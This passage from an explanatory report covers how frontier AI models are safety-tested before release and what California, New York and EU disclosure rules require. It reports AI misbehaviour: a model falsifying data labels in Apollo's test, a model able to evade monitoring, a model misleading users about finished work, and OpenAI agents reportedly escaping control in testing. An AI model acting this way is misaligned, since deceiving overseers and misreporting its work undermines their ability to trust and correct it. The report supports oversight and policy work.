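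OpenAI's control is greatest over results that could affect a launch, because pre-release testers work under confidentiality agreements. It also decides what its system cards include, though it shows testers its summaries so they can check the facts. New York employers have similar power over audits of their hiring software. OpenAI does not always stop testers from publishing, and METR published its full report on GPT-5. But the outside tests of GPT-5 ended only after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely. xAI and Z.ai told the institute that their outside tests ended before wide internal use began.

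### How long testers get

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the test periods that companies and testers have made public, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The table gives some of them and adds Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra:

| Model and release date | Tester | Stated period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
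| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" in METR's report |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests, and all of these periods were shorter. GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving a first version four weeks before the release. The list leaves out every model for which nobody stated a period, and nearly all the models on it are flagships, so it can't show whether developers give testers less time with their riskier models.

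Short assessment periods seem to limit developing new experiments more than repeating existing ones. In three days, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data labels 17 times. With only 500 runs, Apollo would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983⁵⁰⁰). But Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected developing the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. An outside assessment can therefore be missing even when nobody has suppressed a finding.

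### What assessment reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 frontier-model evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025. Seven came from outside bodies such as METR and UK AISI, and the rest from developers. They gave each report between 0 and 2 points on each of nine topics, depending on how fully it covered the topic. The scores measure only the reporting, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could earn full marks on review.

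The reports scored highest on the limitations of the tests (an average of 1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25). They scored lowest on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing about access. Seventeen contained nothing about selection or payment, including all seven from outside bodies. Readers usually had no way to judge how much influence the developer had over the test. Because the outside bodies left out the same information, developers' editing of their own cards can't fully explain the omissions. Confidentiality agreements may have contributed.

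### Outside results in the GPT-6 Astra card

The Astra card gives more detail about access than most of those reports. OpenAI disclosed that Apollo had high-speed access to Astra's written reasoning for only two of its three days. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 showed awareness of being tested. UK AISI ran out of time for some of its tests of how easily people can monitor Astra and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

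The published findings are mixed. SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI does publish some unfavourable results, but readers can't tell whether it left out others that the testers gave it.

Readers can partly check OpenAI's summary when a tester publishes its own account. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the same main result as OpenAI's system card. Irregular also praised OpenAI's commitment to testing and security, so this account does not come from a hostile critic.

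No such check is possible for the four private firms that OpenAI asked to look for jailbreaks, because OpenAI did not name them. It reported that none of them found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria, but not how many less severe ones they found. OpenAI has worked with such firms over many launches, which gives them experience but also a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

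### Government testing bodies

Neither the American nor the British government's testing body appears to publish results for every model it tests. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and NIST announced no commitment to publish the results.

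In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. CAISI continued testing privately, according to the story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In a letter dated 30 June, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). It is unclear whether CAISI has done so. The administration later declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

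The government, not AI developers, caused these gaps. OpenAI was among the companies that urged officials to preserve CAISI's power. The main part of the Astra card contains no CAISI results, but that is poor evidence that OpenAI suppressed any, because less than three months earlier the government had told CAISI to stop publishing.

Governments may have their own reasons to publish selectively. Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. A government competing with China has more reason to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models than those of unreleased American ones.

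UK AISI publishes some results for named models, including those in the Astra card, but its trends report gave only combined results. The institute does not appear to have published a complete list of the models it has tested or a rule for deciding which results to release, so outsiders can't tell what is missing.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessment gives independent testers employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in other industries; the American nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases in AI. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, METR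 and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned only two days, but OpenAI agreed to extra visits so that they could fill gaps in their report.

Even inside OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work and its terms. METR had more freedom with its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information. METR could publish the report without their approval, but it removed some supporting context and did not mark every omission.

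The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues set out four ways to handle the findings. In general, the more the public learns, the less willing a developer may be to take part:

| What becomes public | What outsiders learn | Effect on the developer's willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that an assessment happened | Strongest encouragement, since publicity can do no damage |
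| A statement | The company, purpose and dates | Encourages participation by avoiding most legal and reputational risks |
| A summary report | Main findings, recommendations, and the limits on access | Discourages it somewhat, though rights to redact or block findings would help |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and open questions | Discourages it most, since the report takes more work and exposes more |

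A bare statement could mislead people into thinking that the developer passed. Under either kind of report, the assessors would keep editorial control, and the developer could correct errors and ask for sensitive details to be removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting companies redact security details and trade secrets, for example, but not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

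An exit clause would let the developer block publication of the findings altogether, as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers would then have reason to suspect bad news when findings were withheld, because the developer could have allowed publication and refused. They could not draw that inference if every assessment disclosed only its purpose and dates.

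In the earlier example where half of developers hold results, those scoring below about 41 hide them. If the results came from assessments that developers had to announce, almost no developer would block the findings. But if half of readers assumed that a silent developer was average, developers would hide scores below about 46 without the announcement and below about 33 with it. An exit clause would then let developers hide the worst third of results even when they had to announce the assessments.

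Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could not block findings, but it would publish its response to the assessors' recommendations. Assessors would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to be present continuously. If a developer arranges each assessment separately, it may invite assessors only when it expects them to approve. Even honest, fully published reports would then give too favourable a picture.

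### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 require still stronger evidence and are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

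Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. If an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing any one audit, a company that secretly commissioned five independent audits would have a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). It could then publish a pass and hide the failures. A public register like the one for drug trials would expose this practice.

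A higher assurance level does not by itself give the public more information. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish summarised or redacted reports while the companies' boards, and sometimes regulators, received the full versions. Embedded assessors could probably reach level 2, but a developer with an exit clause could still keep the assessors' findings private. Deeper access would, however, help auditors establish how many models and tests there are. An auditor at level 1 largely has to accept the company's list, while one at level 4 could confirm that the list omitted nothing important.

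## What disclosure laws require and how companies have complied

Three sets of rules limit developers' ability to withhold safety results. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice backed by its AI Act.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties.

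Every frontier developer must publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A smaller company's report only has to give the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a few similar facts. It does not have to include safety results. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing a system card that contains this information.

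The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evade control. A developer that found its model often misled users about finished work, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, would not have to report this unless the finding was part of a catastrophic risk assessment.

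Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of internal use, but companies decide what to promise on each. They must describe their approach to using outside testers, but they don't have to hire any. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

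Developers may redact what they publish only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing protected information, so readers can usually see that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

The public learns much less about internal use. A model counts as deployed only when the developer makes it available to someone else, and access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. Large developers send quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

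Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act, and these can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published nothing would not face a fine under it.

SB 53 may also produce evidence about motives, because it bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general. From 2027 the attorney general must summarise these reports each year without identifying anyone, so a report that a company had hidden a bad result might reach the public only as part of a total.

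### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also removed compulsory outside audits and whistleblower protections, and lowered the fines.

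New York went further than California. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write rules, so it could tighten some requirements without a new statute. The state's attorney general can also enforce parts of the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

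The EU requires developers to give officials more information than American law does, but to give the public less. Its AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this status for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below that line. Companies can show compliance with the act by signing the voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign must show it by other means.

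Signatories to the code send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model by the time they put it on the European market. The report includes how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models. Companies publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already fully assessed. If companies judge safety honestly, the models without summaries should mostly be their safer ones, contrary to what critics suspect.

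| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| What the public gets | Framework, and a report at each release | Much the same as in California | Summaries, where necessary |
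| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million. Reaching that sum under SB 53 would take 600 violations, each given the maximum penalty.

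### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The White House released a plan for a national standard in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, and SB 53 remains in force.

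Political pressure has worked better against bills that had not yet passed. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with the same thresholds as SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53. But on 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She has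 not released the full text. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that the states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### The compute threshold

A law with a compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many took far fewer.

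If Kaplan counted training compute the way SB 53 does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not frontier models under the law. In that case, the law did not require Anthropic to publish reports on them or report safety incidents involving them, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk did not cover their system cards. Anthropic would still need a safety framework for any model that met the definition.

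The gap grows as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a second model could match one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations the year before using only about 0.7 × 10²⁶. SB 53 would cover the first model but not the second, although both could do the same harm.

Outsiders can't easily tell which models fall below the computing threshold, because they rarely know how much computing power a developer used. When a report is missing, they may not know whether the law required one. The same problem arose with New York City's hiring audits. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify.

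Kaplan was responding not to SB 53 but to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on a limit for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objected that later training can greatly improve a model without changing this figure. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index (137 versus 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

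SB 53 avoids part of this problem by counting the computing power used in later training, but it still measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. A law could also cover any model that passed either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. The drawback of a capability threshold is that a developer learns a model's abilities only by testing, whereas it can estimate computing power before training starts. A company that wanted to stay outside the law might also test less.

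Anthropic has published safety results for models across its range. Its recent system cards give misalignment scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. The larger models score better, so Anthropic has documented the models that did worst on this measure as well as those that did best. Kaplan cautioned that larger models are more aware of being tested, which complicates the comparison. For any of these models below SB 53's threshold, publication depends on Anthropic's own policy, and the company could stop without breaking that law.

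### Which risky systems SB 53 reaches

Even well above the compute threshold, much depends on how a company uses or sells its model. The table applies SB 53 to several cases, assuming that each underlying model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train:

| System | Does SB 53 require a public safety report? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, on general release | Yes, by the day of release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, offered to selected partners | Probably, because outside organisations used it for their own work |
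| GPT-5.4 Pro, a high-compute version | Only if it counts as a new or "substantially modified" model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before release | No |
| Anthropic's Model 2, used only by staff | No, but the state must receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its use |
| An agent built on another company's model | Not from the agent's maker, unless its own training or modification brings it under the law |

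The law therefore works best for the powerful models that large companies sell, most of which already had system cards. It could make late reports like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 illegal. It does much less for Pro versions, because the threshold counts the computing power used to train a model, not to answer questions. Each developer also explains in its own framework when it considers a model substantially modified. Models that a company holds back as too dangerous stay out of public view, though the state may learn something about them.

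### The Midas Project's complaints

The first serious dispute over compliance concerned a promise in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet California's and Europe's requirements. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has different safeguards.

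In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards had sections for the four categories. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but that a company then has to follow them.

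OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. This reply addresses only part of the complaint because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

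OpenAI may have failed to follow its own framework if it never assigned the tiers, or failed to publish the results of its assessments if it assigned them privately. SB 53 allows fines for either failure but does not explain how to count violations. The maximum would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier did.

The missing tiers are poor evidence that OpenAI hid bad news. They were missing from all three releases, so the omission did not depend on which model was riskier. OpenAI had already announced that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, so leaving out a cyber tier concealed little. It had also published evidence relevant to loss of control, warning that Astra could evade monitoring when told to and reporting no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. But readers lack OpenAI's overall judgement of the danger,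 so they cannot check whether it applied the safeguards it had promised.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, which should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disagreed, saying the requirement was meant for models that could also work on their own over long periods. Both complaints are about what a company's own document requires, and a company that writes ambiguous rules has an advantage in such disputes.

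### What California's attorney general did

There is no public sign that the state has acted on the Midas Project's allegations. Attorney General Rob Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena in late September, but it concerned cybersecurity incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added only that the department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

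Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

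The department stated that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The company allegedly responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are accurate, a regulator with legal powers obtained a total that outsiders could not have worked out from system cards, but still could not get the details.

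SB 53's reporting rule may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The law mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in apparently caused none of these. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI asked California to require that models be monitored during training and testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

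### What a redacted report can hide

Outsiders can rarely compare a public risk report with its private version, but Anthropic let METR examine both versions of its August report, along with other internal data, over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

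Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. SB 53 permits redactions for similar reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and public safety. METR's finding, which readers learned of only because Anthropic had invited the review, shows that a long and often unflattering report can still give too mild an impression of a major risk. It does not establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

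### Effects on testing and promises

SB 53 probably discourages optional tests less than the theory of compulsory disclosure suggests, because a large developer has to publish results only for the catastrophic risk assessments it conducts under its framework. It can run an exploratory test outside the framework and keep the result private, even if the test finds a problem, as long as it makes no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

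The law gives companies a stronger reason to promise less. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of missing any one commitment in the rush before a launch. If the commitments are independent, it has about a 10% chance of breaking at least one of two, and a 40% chance of breaking at least one of ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A rival that promised only to "consider appropriate tests" would almost never be in breach. The fines are too small to worry a leading developer much, but an official finding that it broke the law could hurt its reputation and help people who sue it.

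OpenAI's framework shows that companies still make specific promises, perhaps because European rules and customers expect them. California's response to the missing tiers will affect whether they continue. If the state fined OpenAI, other companies might remove such tiers from their frameworks. If it ignored a clear breach, companies could make promises without having to keep them. Setting minimum contents for every framework would reduce both problems, since a company could no longer lower its legal risk by being vague. Singer and colleagues list how much detail to require among the choices California still faces.

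Outside auditors could check the promises that remain. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could determine whether the company had assigned its models to risk tiers and kept the results private, or had never assigned them.
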